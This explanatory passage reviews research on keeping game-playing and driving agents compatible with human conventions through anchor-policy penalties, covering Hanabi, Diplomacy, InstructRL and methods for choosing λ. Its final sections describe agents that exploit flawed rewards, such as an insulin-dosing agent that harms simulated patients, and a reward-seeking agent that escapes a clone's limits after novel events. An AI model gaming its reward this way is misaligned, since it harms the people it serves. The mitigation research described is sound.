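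The evidence that the proxies resemble people is mostly indirect. They give hints about as often as people do, and have similar amounts of information about the cards they play. In one two-player game examined move by move, the proxies followed the community's conventions on 88% of turns. One mistake was going three turns in a row without acting on a signal to play a blue 3. Dizdarević and colleagues have not tested the proxies with people, and they call this the most important remaining check.

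Averages like these can also hide the loss of rare conventions, which Fukushima and Puphal's small clones failed to learn. One is a hint that points to a card other than the one it touches. Only about 2% of plays in the challenge's public two-player games follow such hints. The challenge's proxies may have learned these conventions because they trained on far more data, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them. If the proxies did not learn them, an agent could do well in the challenge and still confuse experienced players.

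### How methods rank with little human data

Entrants may use only 3,079 human games, about 2% of the full collection. These are 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, all with scores of at least 13. The full dataset and the proxies stay private so that entrants cannot train on them. Each team registers its experiment in advance and gets one evaluation run, with 1,000 games for each number of players. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts human moves.

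The table gives the average scores of the organizers' own baselines with the proxies.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Public set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a penalty | Public set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
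| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Public set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to a clone, for reference* | Full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| *The proxies themselves, for reference* | Full set | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In two-player games, the best method under the challenge's rules is off-belief learning, which uses no human data. It beats the best response to a clone by 1.6 points and self-play with a penalty by over 8. The organizers conclude that current methods can't make good use of a small set of human games. They had no three-player version of the off-belief agent to test.

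The small clone is probably the main weakness. It predicts 46% of human moves in two-player games, compared with 67% for clones trained on the full collection. When the organizers trained a best response to a clone of the full two-player data, the best response's score rose from 19.41 to 22.59, almost equal to the proxies' own 22.76. This agent also had no penalty, so a best response does not always need a penalty to do well with a human proxy. However, the proxies and the clone learned from the same games and may share errors that people don't make.

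In driving, 30 minutes of human data, or about 18,000 actions, was enough for a useful anchor. The challenge's baselines had more training data, 1,000 two-player Hanabi games or about 65,000 actions, but self-play with a penalty still did badly. The map and the goal determine much of what a driving agent should do. A Hanabi player has to learn what a hint means in many different situations, and each convention may appear only a few times in the data.

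Predicting people's moves is also a different skill from playing well with them. With the public data, self-play with a penalty predicted 40% of people's moves in two-player games. The best response to a clone predicted only 25%, but scored almost seven points more with the proxies. It may have learned moves that people rarely choose but that the proxies still respond to well.

The exact ranking is less reliable than the large gaps. The clone and the penalized agent had networks with memory, but the best response to the clone did not, so these agents differ in more than their training method. The organizers trained plain self-play and the population method with only one random seed each. In three-player games, an entrant's agent sometimes fills two of the seats, so its score also depends on how well it works with a copy of itself.

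Scores also depend heavily on the proxy. The fourth-level off-belief agents in the 2021 paper averaged 16.76 points with a clone of BoardGameArena players, over four points less than the fourth-level agent scored with the newer proxies. The newer proxies rarely make the blunders that reduce a clone's score to zero, and they follow the conventions of a different community. Either difference could explain the higher score.

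AH2AC2, the organizers' online summary of the challenge, lists these baselines and no entries from other teams. Its language-model results come from DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long since surpassed, and cover 100 games per setting instead of 1,000. Adding a description of the community's conventions to the prompt raised the model's two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91, but it still scored 0 in at least half of those games. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) has since tested a range of language models in games with two to five players and trained models on two new Hanabi datasets. It compares their scores with those in human game records, which is a different test from playing with people or with the challenge's proxies.

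## Replacing human data with a written instruction

Researchers have large collections of human play for only a few tasks, such as driving and popular board games. People starting a new task together often settle on a convention by talking, and InstructRL (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) works in a similar way. A person describes a convention in a sentence or two, a language model turns the description into an anchor policy, and the agent trains by self-play with a penalty for departing from that policy. InstructRL uses no human games, unlike Cicero, whose anchor also depends on language but comes from a clone trained on human games.

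### From a sentence to an anchor policy

A *language prior* is an anchor policy that comes from asking a language model which actions fit a written instruction. Hu and Sadigh build it in four steps:

1. A simple program describes in words what the agent has just observed, such as the partner's last move.
2. The program also describes each legal action in words.
3. The language model receives the instruction, the observation and an action, and its output gives the action a score x(a) for how well it fits.
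4. The scores become probabilities through τ(a) = exp(β x(a)) / Σ exp(β x(b)), summed over the legal actions b. A larger β favors the best-fitting actions more strongly.

The instruction stays the same throughout training, and nobody gives the agent feedback along the way.

The language prior then takes the place of the human clone in the penalty. One version, instructQ, uses the same form of Q-learning as piKL3. Apart from random moves for exploration, the agent takes the action with the largest

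Q(s, a) + λ ln τ(a | s).

The other version, instructPPO, maximizes

J(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ).

In practice it minimizes −A ln π(a | s) + λ D(π ‖ τ) on each turn, where A estimates how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average in that situation. (The paper prints the overall objective with a plus sign, which would reward the agent for leaving the prior, but the training loss has the right sign.)

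*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024) uses the same penalty to help the agent learn faster, with a prior that supplies general knowledge about which actions make sense in a task. InstructRL instead uses its prior to choose among policies that all earn about the same reward.

### Say-Select

Hu and Sadigh first tested the idea in a small game. Five balls lie on a table, each worth either +1 or −1. Alice can see the values, but Bob can't. On each turn, Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. The pair earns the value of the ball, which then goes back on the table with a value of −1. A pair that plays perfectly collects every +1 ball and then ends the game.

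People would probably have Bob take the ball whose number Alice says, and quit when she repeats her last number to signal that nothing good is left. But there are 120 ways to match five numbers to five balls, and all work equally well. In other perfect codes, the meaning of a number depends on the number before it. Two runs of ordinary Q-learning produced different codes, both perfect in self-play and hard for a person to guess.

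Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner". GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, took this sentence and Alice's latest number as input, and scored each of Bob's actions by how strongly it predicted the corresponding number as the next text. Bob trained with λ = 0.25, and Alice trained without a prior. All 10 runs reached the natural code.

The prior probably matters most early in training. Before Bob has learned anything about the rewards, the prior largely determines what he does, so he tends to pick up the ball Alice names. Alice then earns more by naming good balls, and Bob is rewarded for following her. If the pair had already settled on another code, the prior would have come too late to change it. Following the instruction could then turn a +1 into a −1, and at λ = 0.25 the prior would have to favor the instructed ball by about 3,000 to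 1 to outweigh that loss of 2 points.

The prior can't indicate when Bob should quit, because the prompt contains only Alice's latest number. Hu and Sadigh note that a model of this size does not work out when to quit, but even a much better model could not detect a repeat from that prompt. Bob's own policy depends on Alice's last two numbers, and he learns from the reward when to quit. If Alice repeats "3", picking up ball 3 loses a point and quitting loses nothing. With λ = 0.25, Bob quits unless the prior favors ball 3 over quitting by more than about 55 to 1.

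### Two Hanabi conventions from two instructions

Experienced Hanabi players often use one kind of hint, color or rank, to point out cards to play and the other to point out cards to save, such as the last red 3. Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for using color hints to point out cards to play and another for using rank hints. Under the color instruction, the agent should play cards that its partner points out by color. If its partner does anything else, the agent may hint color itself. The rank instruction is the same, with "color" and "rank" swapped.

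A version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters supplied the prior. Hu and Sadigh gave it the instruction, the partner's last move and one possible action, and asked whether to take that action. The action scored 1 if the model was more likely to answer "yes" than "no", and 0 otherwise. The prompts named card positions with letters, because numbers could be confused with ranks. Hu and Sadigh collected all 3,852 answers for each instruction before training began. Their bill for the whole project, including tuning the instructions, was about $200.

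The resulting prior is weak. InstructQ uses β = 1, so an action with a "yes" is only e (about 2.7) times as likely as one with a "no". If the partner points out one card by color and 20 actions are legal, the prior gives 12.5% to playing that card and 4.6% to each of the other actions, including terrible ones. At the starting value of λ = 0.15, the agent gives up at most 0.15 points to follow the instruction.

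Hu and Sadigh rounded the answers to 0 or 1 because the model's probabilities favored some actions over others for irrelevant reasons. In one case, the partner had pointed out cards A and C by rank. The model gave a 4% chance of "yes" to playing card B but less than 0.01% to playing card E, although both answers should have been "no". Used as a prior, a ratio of 400 to 1 would give playing B a 0.9-point advantage over playing E at λ = 0.15.

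Such a small push can decide the convention because training starts from a first-level off-belief-learning agent, which uses color and rank hints about equally and has almost no conventions to unlearn. Fukushima and colleagues found that the cards played by agents of this type had an average failure chance of only 7.8%, judging by the literal content of the hints, compared with 24.1% for fifth-level agents. Once an instructed agent starts to play more cards after color hints, those hints become more valuable to its partner, which strengthens the habit.

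The penalty can therefore shrink without undoing the convention. InstructQ halves λ after every 50,000 training batches, and λ is below 0.01 by the last of five stages. The table shows each method's average scores over three runs, both in self-play and when agents from different runs are paired.

| Method | Self-play | Between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no instruction | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, color | 23.78 | 23.77 |
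| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 | 23.78 |
| PPO, no instruction | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| InstructPPO, color | 24.25 | 24.23 |
| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 |

The instructions lowered the agents' self-play scores by at most 0.2 points. Separate runs agree very well with an instruction, but they also agree without one, so the shared starting policy is the more likely cause. Hu and Sadigh list this consistency among its benefits.

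The instructions changed how the agents gave hints. The Q-learning baseline used both color and rank hints to point out playable cards, while the instructed agents strongly favored the type named in their instruction. They also mostly played cards for which they knew that property. For example, the color agents usually played cards whose color they knew.

A two-sentence instruction covers only a small part of what experienced players do, though. In the human games that Fukushima and colleagues analyzed, 5% of the cards played were ones no hint had pointed to. These cards failed 46 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content, so the players must have had other ways to tell which cards were safe.

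### People had to read the instruction too

Ten people then each played three games in random order: one with the Q-learning baseline, one with an instructQ agent whose instruction they could not see, and one with the other instructQ agent after reading its instruction. A team that lost all three lives scored 0, so the other columns give the average score of the games that people finished.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average of finished games |
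|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning baseline | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| InstructQ, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| InstructQ, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Reading the instruction mostly helped people avoid losing the game, and it made little difference to the score in games they finished. This makes sense if the main danger is a misread hint. For example, when a person hints a rank to save a card, the baseline may play the card and lose a life.

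When people could see the instruction, which told them what the hints meant, the instructed agents scored 8.9 points more than the baseline. The standard error of that difference is about 4.0 if we treat the averages as independent, so it is probably real despite the small sample. But when people could not see the instruction, the instructed agents scored 2 points less than the baseline, a difference well within chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that training on an instruction makes an agent easier to play with for someone who doesn't know the convention.

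It is unclear how much the special training contributed to that gain, because nobody described the baseline's strategy to the players. A fair description could be as short as "a hint of either kind usually means 'play this card', and most often concerns the newest card." People who read that might have done much better with the baseline too. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of agent with and without a description. They could also give some players a vague or irrelevant description, to check whether reading any advice makes people play more carefully.

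Training on an instruction still has two advantages over describing a finished agent. People can choose the convention instead of having to learn whichever one the agent happened to reach. The convention is also more likely to have a short description. Some self-play agents use a different private meaning for nearly every hint, and a list of those meanings would be hard to remember during a game.

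The players' opinions were consistent with their scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 6.0 to the statement that the agent's strategy matched its instruction and 6.2 to the statement that the instruction helped them. Players who read the instruction also found the agents more predictable and trustworthy than did players who met the same policies without it.

### Errors in the prior

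Hu and Sadigh compared the language model's answers with those of a rule-based program that answered every question correctly. With the full instructions, the model made no mistakes. In Hanabi, then, a programmer could have replaced the model with a few rules. A language model should be more useful where the situations or instructions are too varied for such rules, but this experiment did not test that.

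A shorter instruction, which didn't list the other moves a partner might make, led to 113 wrong answers for color and 110 for rank, about 3% of the total. In nearly all the color mistakes, the model approved playing a card that the partner had just pointed out with a rank hint, which is the opposite of the convention.

Agents trained on the short instruction still learned the right convention. Color agents trained on it averaged 23.75 points when paired with agents trained on the full instruction, compared with 23.80 for pairs that had both trained on the full one. For rank agents, the scores were 23.71 and 23.77. The researchers also flipped answers at random, and the scores did not drop noticeably until 10% to 15% of the answers were wrong.

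These differences look tiny partly because ignoring the convention completely loses only 2 to 3 points in this test. The baseline, which had no instruction, still averaged 21.86 points with the color agents and 21.13 with the rank agents. A loss of 0.05 is small even compared with 2 to 3 points.

### Adding the instruction only at play time

Because retraining an agent for every new partner is slow, Hu and Sadigh tried giving the instruction to an agent that was already trained. They kept the Q-learning baseline's Q-values unchanged and had it choose its moves by instructQ's rule.

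This hardly improved the baseline's scores. At the best values of λ, its score rose from 21.86 to 22.04 with the color agents and from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agents, while agents that train on the same instruction reach about 23.8 together. The gains are less than twice their standard errors of about 0.1, and finding the right λ would take many games. Larger values made the scores worse, and the baseline's self-play score fell steadily as λ grew.

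A likely reason is that the Q-values come from games with a partner who uses both kinds of hint. The prior can push the agent to play a card after a color hint, but the agent's estimates of that play's value still reflect the old partner. Search with piKL can work without retraining because it calculates new values before each move, using a model of human play as the partner. InstructRL lacks a model of the new partner and has only a rough list of approved moves.

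### Ordinary word meanings as the anchor

Instructions can define a new convention, but most words already have meanings that people share. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) uses these shared meanings as the anchor to model how people understand more than a sentence's literal meaning.

The starting point is a *signaling game*, in which a speaker chooses an utterance to convey a meaning and a listener guesses the meaning. Both earn 1 point if the guess is right, and the speaker may lose points for a long utterance. Such games have many equilibria. To distinguish a blue square from a purple one, the speaker and listener can use "blue" and "purple" as usual, but they would score just as well if they both called the blue square "purple" and the purple one "green".

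The anchor removes this tie. If U is a player's expected reward, the speaker and the listener maximize

U_S − λ_S D(π_S ‖ τ_S) and U_L − λ_L D(π_L ‖ τ_L),

where τ_S describes how people usually express a meaning and τ_L how they usually interpret an utterance. The model finds the resulting policies with piKL-hedge, the same algorithm that plans moves in Diplomacy.

The method can produce a meaning that is not in the anchor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Avery ate either some but not all of the cookies, or all of them, with equal probability. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so the default listener who hears it guesses each meaning half the time. "All" is true only if Avery ate them all, and the default speaker who means "all" uses each word half the time. Both players have a λ of 0.2.

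If the speaker means "all", saying "all" always works, while saying "some" works half the time. Dividing this difference of 0.5 by λ gives log odds of 2.5, so the speaker now says "all" 92% of the time. A listener who hears "some" can then be 93% sure that Avery left some cookies. That guess is worth 0.86 points more than the other, so the listener now makes it 99% of the time. A speaker who means "all" then says "all" 99% of the time, and the two settle there.

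"Some" has come to mean "some but not all", as it does in conversation. The reverse code, in which "all" means only some of the cookies, is impossible because the anchor gives that use of "all" zero probability, which makes the penalty infinite.

Jacob and colleagues get the same result for "some", and also explain why "I got the car to start" suggests that something was wrong with the car. The longer phrase takes more effort than "I started the car", so speakers save it for the rarer situation. The usual alternative, the rational speech act model, needs substantial changes to explain this case. In that model, speakers and listeners reason about each other in turn, starting from literal meanings.

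Regularized Conventions fits data from people only slightly better than rational speech acts does. On four tasks in which people judged what a word probably referred to, the correlation with their judgments was 0.960 for Regularized Conventions and 0.951 for rational speech acts, each with its best settings, and 0.736 for the default meanings alone. In a larger set of 46,994 descriptions of colors, Regularized Conventions identified the intended color 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for rational speech acts and 83.3% for the default meanings.

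In the color task, the default meanings came from networks trained on people's descriptions. Using word meanings as an anchor may therefore also require human data, although people produce such data whenever they speak or write. These tests all measure how well the model predicts people's interpretations, and none had a person communicate with an agent that used the model.

### Language models and conventions without a specific instruction

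Since language models learn from so much human text, an agent might be able to ask one what people would naturally do instead of using a written instruction. This is risky because in the lamp game, current models gave different answers about what Alice's lamp meant, although she could have given up 5 points to show Bob the animal instead.

Further tests by Hayler and colleagues show how much the models' answers depend on wording. With the payoffs unchanged, calling the signals "red light" and "blue light" instead of "on" and "off" made GPT models more likely to take the safe option and show Bob the animal, but made two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, less likely to do so. InstructRL limits this problem by rounding the model's answers and keeping λ small, but a language prior without a clear instruction would be much more sensitive to wording.

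Models don't reliably share a convention with their own copies either. When also told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 went from showing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%. It relied on the lamp instead, and coordination got worse.

The same thing happened when models wrote a complete program for both players. Many of the programs sorted the options to find a code, but in different orders. Some put "on" first and matched it with "cat", the first animal in alphabetical order. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they matched "cat" with "off". In German the order of the animals is reversed, because "Hund" comes before "Katze".

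In another game, players had to choose the same lever. One lever was worth slightly more, at 1.01 points, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-scoring lever. Either choice makes sense, but the two models fail when paired because they choose different levers.

Models did better when the words offered one clear interpretation. In a game where a player guesses a card from a related hint, models that chose their moves one at a time scored as well as people had in earlier research, and used the same kinds of reasoning. They still occasionally made mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. This is some evidence that a language model can supply human conventions without an instruction when people share a strong intuition.

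Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written principles, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. Under this definition, a model should avoid any signal it could swap for an equivalent one and any division of roles the players could reverse. With these principles in the prompt, models playing the lamp game consistently showed the animal and earned the safe 5 points. Across nine small games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

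This instruction expresses other-play's idea and has a similar limit. If both players had read "a lit lamp means cat", they would have earned 10 points. The general principles also stopped models from forming a new convention during play in games that allowed it. For programs, the principles helped in only two games. A shorter definition, found by having a language model repeatedly revise and test candidates, worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the gains for other models were modest.

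More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to choose the safe option in the lamp game. But newer models are not always better at this, since GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) goes further than instructRL by having a language model write the whole policy. The model produces two decision trees for the kitchen game Overcooked, one that predicts what the partner will do and one that uses the prediction to choose an action. People can read the trees, so they could in principle check which convention the agent follows before playing with it. In tests, the agent played with six kinds of trained partner, including a behavior clone.

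### How well language models play Hanabi

In 2023, Hu and Sadigh wrote that even the largest language model could not play Hanabi at a human level, which was one reason to use reinforcement learning to play the game instead. That gap has since narrowed a lot. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* reports tests of 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in teams of two to five copies. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The scoring was lenient because teams kept their points after losing all three lives. The strongest models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

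Models that reason at length before answering scored above 13, and the others scored below 10. When the prompt added strategy tips, a list of what each card could still be and a request to calculate probabilities, most reasoning models improved, while all but one of the others got worse. Models also lost points when they had to keep track of past hints themselves, about 1.2 for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

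Mixed teams did not collapse as teams of self-play agents do. Replacing one of five o4-mini players with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. Mixed teams may do better in Hanabi than in the lamp game because a Hanabi team can score fairly well by reading hints literally, while the lamp has no literal meaning. The test covers only one pair of models, and Hayler and colleagues did find clashes in a smaller version of Hanabi. There, the player receiving a hint often assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, but the player giving the hint did not.

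Training on Hanabi can make up for a model's small size. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of o3's play, along with a language model's ratings of the possible moves. Its score rose by 7.5 points, to about 12. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), BERT and DistilBERT, two small and much older language models, reached up to 23 points after training on the game. But a high score doesn't make a model a good partner for people. A model that learns from o3, for example, picks up o3's habits, whether or not people share them.

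In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points with a copy of itself under lenient scoring, but 5.43 with the human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues under the strict rule. The different scoring rules explain some of the gap, and the different partners probably explain some of it too.

In that challenge, the model read a description of the conventions, but its partner did not. With the description, the model gained 4.5 points in two-player games. Each prompt was tested over 100 games, so the standard error of that gain is at most about 1.6 points, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. In three-player games, the description made almost no difference.

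## Setting the strength of the penalty: score against human compatibility

Researchers have to choose λ whether the anchor comes from recorded games or from an instruction. The best value depends on how they define compatibility with people, and the studies use five measures that can give conflicting results.

### Measures of human compatibility

The easiest measure to run is how often an agent predicts people's moves in games held out of training. It needs no partner and detects human habits directly. But it counts harmless and disastrous differences equally, and because every test position comes from human play, it also doesn't test how the agent copes after its own mistakes. Cornelisse and colleagues report a gap between prediction and safe driving for the driving clone that learned from 30 minutes of data. On each part of an action, such as how far to move forward, the clone came within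 five steps of the driver's choice on the simulator's fine scale 87% of the time on average, but it completed only 37% of trips safely.

Comparing whole trajectories catches errors that build up, because the agent acts for an entire episode before the comparison. But the recordings also contain errors. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse took recorded trips, removed every collision and every departure from the road, and computed the Waymo realism score of the result. The edited trips scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the challenge's leaderboard. Many of the removed errors probably never happened. In 5,000 recorded scenes, 4.2% of trajectories seemed to include a collision and 16.3% seemed to leave the road, which Cornelisse attributes to labeling mistakes. The score also ignores timing, which matters a great deal when two drivers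 decide who goes first.

Playing with human proxies tests cooperation directly, and researchers can run thousands of games. But the agent may learn to rely on the proxy's flaws. Hu and colleagues' plain best response averaged 23.19 points with the clone it trained with but 16.73 with strangers. Weak players among the strangers may account for some of that drop.

The proxies are meant to predict agents' scores with people. Even those scores depend on the agent's skill, its conventions, and how well people adapt to it. An agent may score well because its partners have learned to work around it.

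Asking people which agent they would rather play with can reveal problems that scores don't show. Diplodocus-High ranked first in the tournament with people, but one of the three Diplomacy experts that Bakhtin and colleagues consulted said it was the agent they would least like to work with, because it seemed to act only in its own interest. The same expert called it the most human-like of the four agents. The experts only reviewed finished games, though, so their answers may differ from those of people who had played with the agent. Such judgments are also slow to collect. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* describes models that learn to predict whether people will find an agent's movements human-like. Using these models is faster but adds another proxy.

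### How score and human-likeness change with λ

Jacob and colleagues' Hanabi search shows the usual pattern most clearly. A small penalty improves both the score and the accuracy at predicting people. As the penalty's weight, λ, grows further, accuracy keeps rising but the score falls. Above about λ = 10, accuracy stays level, and the agent's play gradually becomes the same as the clone's.

The early improvement needs an explanation, because in the simplest case it is impossible. Take a single decision with a fixed partner and exactly known values Q. If b = 1/λ, the formula for the best penalized policy gives

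d(expected Q)/db = Var(Q) and dD/db = b Var(Q),

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q under the agent's policy and D is its divergence from the anchor. A variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty can only raise the expected reward or leave it unchanged. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that an extra unit of divergence, called a *nat*, earns λ points. In other words, λ is the price of moving away from the anchor, in points per nat.

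One way a penalty can raise the score with people is by breaking ties. Two hints may work equally well with a copy of the agent, which understands both, while a person understands only the usual one. Even a tiny λ then makes the agent choose the usual hint, without lowering its self-play score.

The λ needed also depends on the error in the estimated values. With a standard error of 0.22 points, roughly that of the Hanabi search, the best-looking of 20 equally good actions will seem about 0.41 points better than it is, and an agent without a penalty will take it. If people choose one of these actions ten times as often as any other, a λ of 0.5 gives that action an advantage of 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15 points, and the errors will rarely be large enough to outweigh it. A longer search has smaller errors, so it should need a smaller λ.

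Third, partners often follow human habits, so an agent that plans for those habits predicts its partners better, as probably happened in Diplomacy.

The table gives one setting from each of several studies. Parentheses show the result without a penalty, unless they name another comparison.

| Study | λ | Score | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, Diplomacy | 0.001 | 52.7% among six clones (46.5%) | Predicts moves about 6% better than without a penalty |
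| Bakhtin and colleagues, Diplomacy | 0.0001 for its own moves | 28% in the agent pool (DORA 13%) | 27% with people (DORA 13%) |
| Hu and colleagues, Hanabi | 0.1 in training, 2 in play | 22.99–23.34 with simulated players | 17.18 with strangers (16.73) |
| Dizdarević and colleagues, three-player Hanabi | 0.1–0.15 | 20.88–21.21 in self-play (3.99) | Predicts 44% of moves (clone 51%) |
| Hu and Sadigh, Hanabi | 0.15, falling below 0.01 | 23.8–23.9 in self-play (24.0) | 18.70 with people who read the instruction, 7.80 with others (9.80) |
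| Cornelisse and Vinitsky, driving | 0.06 | 6.4% collisions in self-play (8.9%) | 14.7% collisions with replayed drivers (27.3%) |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, driving | 0.075, with 30 minutes of data | 96.8% safe trips (96.7%) | 0.7% at-fault collisions with replayed drivers (2.1%) |

Most of these agents lost little or no score because of the penalty. But researchers usually report settings that worked, so the table doesn't show how easy it is to find a setting that works.

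### Why λ does not carry over between tasks

λ is measured in points per nat, so it has to grow with the size of the rewards. This accounts for some of the difference between the Hanabi and Diplomacy values in the table. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reduce this dependence by setting λ to a multiple of the standard deviation of rewards under the anchor policy. They tried multiples from 0.01 to 1 for most tasks in their paper, *Correlated Proxies*, which studies agents that exploit flawed rewards.

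The divergence also depends on the number of actions. If the anchor spreads its probability evenly over 20 Hanabi actions, always choosing one of them has a divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. The latest driving simulator allows 51 × 51 × 127 combinations of movements, so always choosing one of them under an even anchor has a divergence of 12.7 nats. In Diplomacy, suppose a player gives each of ten units an order that the clone considers half as likely as the usual one. If the clone treats the units as independent, the log-probability of the combined action is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, lower than that of the usual action.

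The total penalty also grows with the length of the game when training applies it on every turn. An agent that always takes an action with an anchor probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats per turn. At λ = 0.1, that comes to 0.7 points over 10 turns and 4.2 points over 60. piKL search applies the penalty only to the move it is choosing, so the same λ has a different meaning there. In the driving studies, λ weights the penalty against PPO's training loss instead of points, and the two policies are swapped in the divergence.

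### Choosing a value

The tolerance formula gives a starting value for λ. If people prefer one action by 20 to 1, and the agent should give up at most 0.3 points to follow them, λ should be about 0.3/ln 20, or 0.1. Researchers can then try values above and below that, along with λ = 0 and the plain clone.

Researchers should compare penalty strengths using human proxies that learned from different games than the anchor did, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked by splitting their data. If the proxy shares the anchor's mistakes, the test will favor staying too close to the anchor. Accuracy at predicting moves is a poor way to choose the strength, because in Hanabi the agent with λ = 10 had practically the same accuracy as the clone, which plays far worse.

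Researchers can test only a few settings with people. In the games with strangers, piKL3's scores had a standard deviation of about 9.6 points. Researchers would need about 730 independent games with each of two settings to measure the difference between them with a standard error of half a point. One of the settings should be λ = 0, the comparison missing from the piKL3 experiments.

### Small differences over a whole episode

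An agent can stay close to the anchor at every step and still end up in states that are rare under the anchor. The divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so small differences add up.

Suppose a car makes 90 steering choices in nine seconds, and each moves it 10 centimeters to the left or right. The anchor chooses left half the time, and the agent chooses left 60% of the time. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per choice, but the agent ends up 1.8 meters to the left on average, about half a lane. It drifts at least that far left in 54% of trips, compared with 4% for the anchor. The divergence over all 90 choices totals 1.8 nats, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.18 points, and any larger gain in score would outweigh it.

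A single choice can matter just as much if it decides the rest of the trip. If the anchor turns into the wrong lane 1% of the time and the agent 5%, the divergence at that choice is only 0.04 nats.

### Penalizing the situations an agent reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. This distribution is called the *occupancy measure*, written μ. Their agent maximizes

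J(π) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_τ),

where χ² is the average of μ_π/μ_τ − 1 over what the agent visits. It penalizes rare situations more heavily than KL does. If the agent reaches a situation 100 times as often as the anchor, the ratio is 100 but its logarithm is only 4.6. Since nobody can compute μ directly in a large task, a second network learns to tell the two policies' visits apart, and its output provides an estimate.

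One test used a simulator of diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent whose insulin doses are each only slightly smaller than the anchor's can still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows how well the patient did, in thousands of points, where higher is better.

| Training | Result for the patient |
|---|---|
| Anchor policy | −72.6 |
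| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on visits | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −47.6 |
| Trained on the patient's health directly | −43.4 |

In a traffic simulator, penalizing actions already gave most of the benefit. All these results use the λ that scored best for each method on the true reward, which a developer would not have. The experiments also had no human partners.

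A penalty on visits could catch the drifting car, but for conventions it could also discourage skill. Suppose a Hanabi clone gets a perfect score in 1% of games and the agent gets one in 30%. Their final results alone differ by about 0.78 nats, even if the agent follows every human convention.

Sometimes no λ works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe policy, one that exploits a flawed reward, and an ideal one trained on the true reward. The researchers looked for a λ at which the penalized score ranks the ideal policy first. With a KL penalty on visits and one way of choosing actions, they found one in all ten training runs in one world and in no runs in the other three. With another way of choosing actions, they found one in 40% of runs in one world, 50% in another, and none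 in the other two.

The same problem can arise with conventions. In an invented example, a clone scores 15 points in self-play, a skilled agent that keeps human conventions scores 22, and an agent with a private code scores 24. The skilled agent is at a distance of 7 from the clone. If the agent with the private code is at a distance of 10, the skilled agent ranks first for any λ between 0.67 and 1. If that distance is only 8, no λ works, because it must be above 2 to rule out the private code but below 1 to keep the agent from falling back on the clone.

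### When a clone cannot rule things out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to a clone does not guarantee staying close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the clone has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The clone is still an excellent model of people, because their divergence from it is only 0.01. An agent that copies the clone has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

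A reward-seeking agent can take such an action much more often than the clone does. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized learner, this danger is greatest after an event unlike anything in its training data. A careful predictor must then allow for many kinds of behavior, especially simple ones. The agent can switch to a policy that earns almost the maximum reward, and the divergence this requires stays below a fixed limit however long the agent then acts. That limit rises extremely slowly with more training data.

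Another experiment used the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. A fixed λ failed because the agent ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, and values large enough to prevent this kept it from learning. The researchers instead set a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

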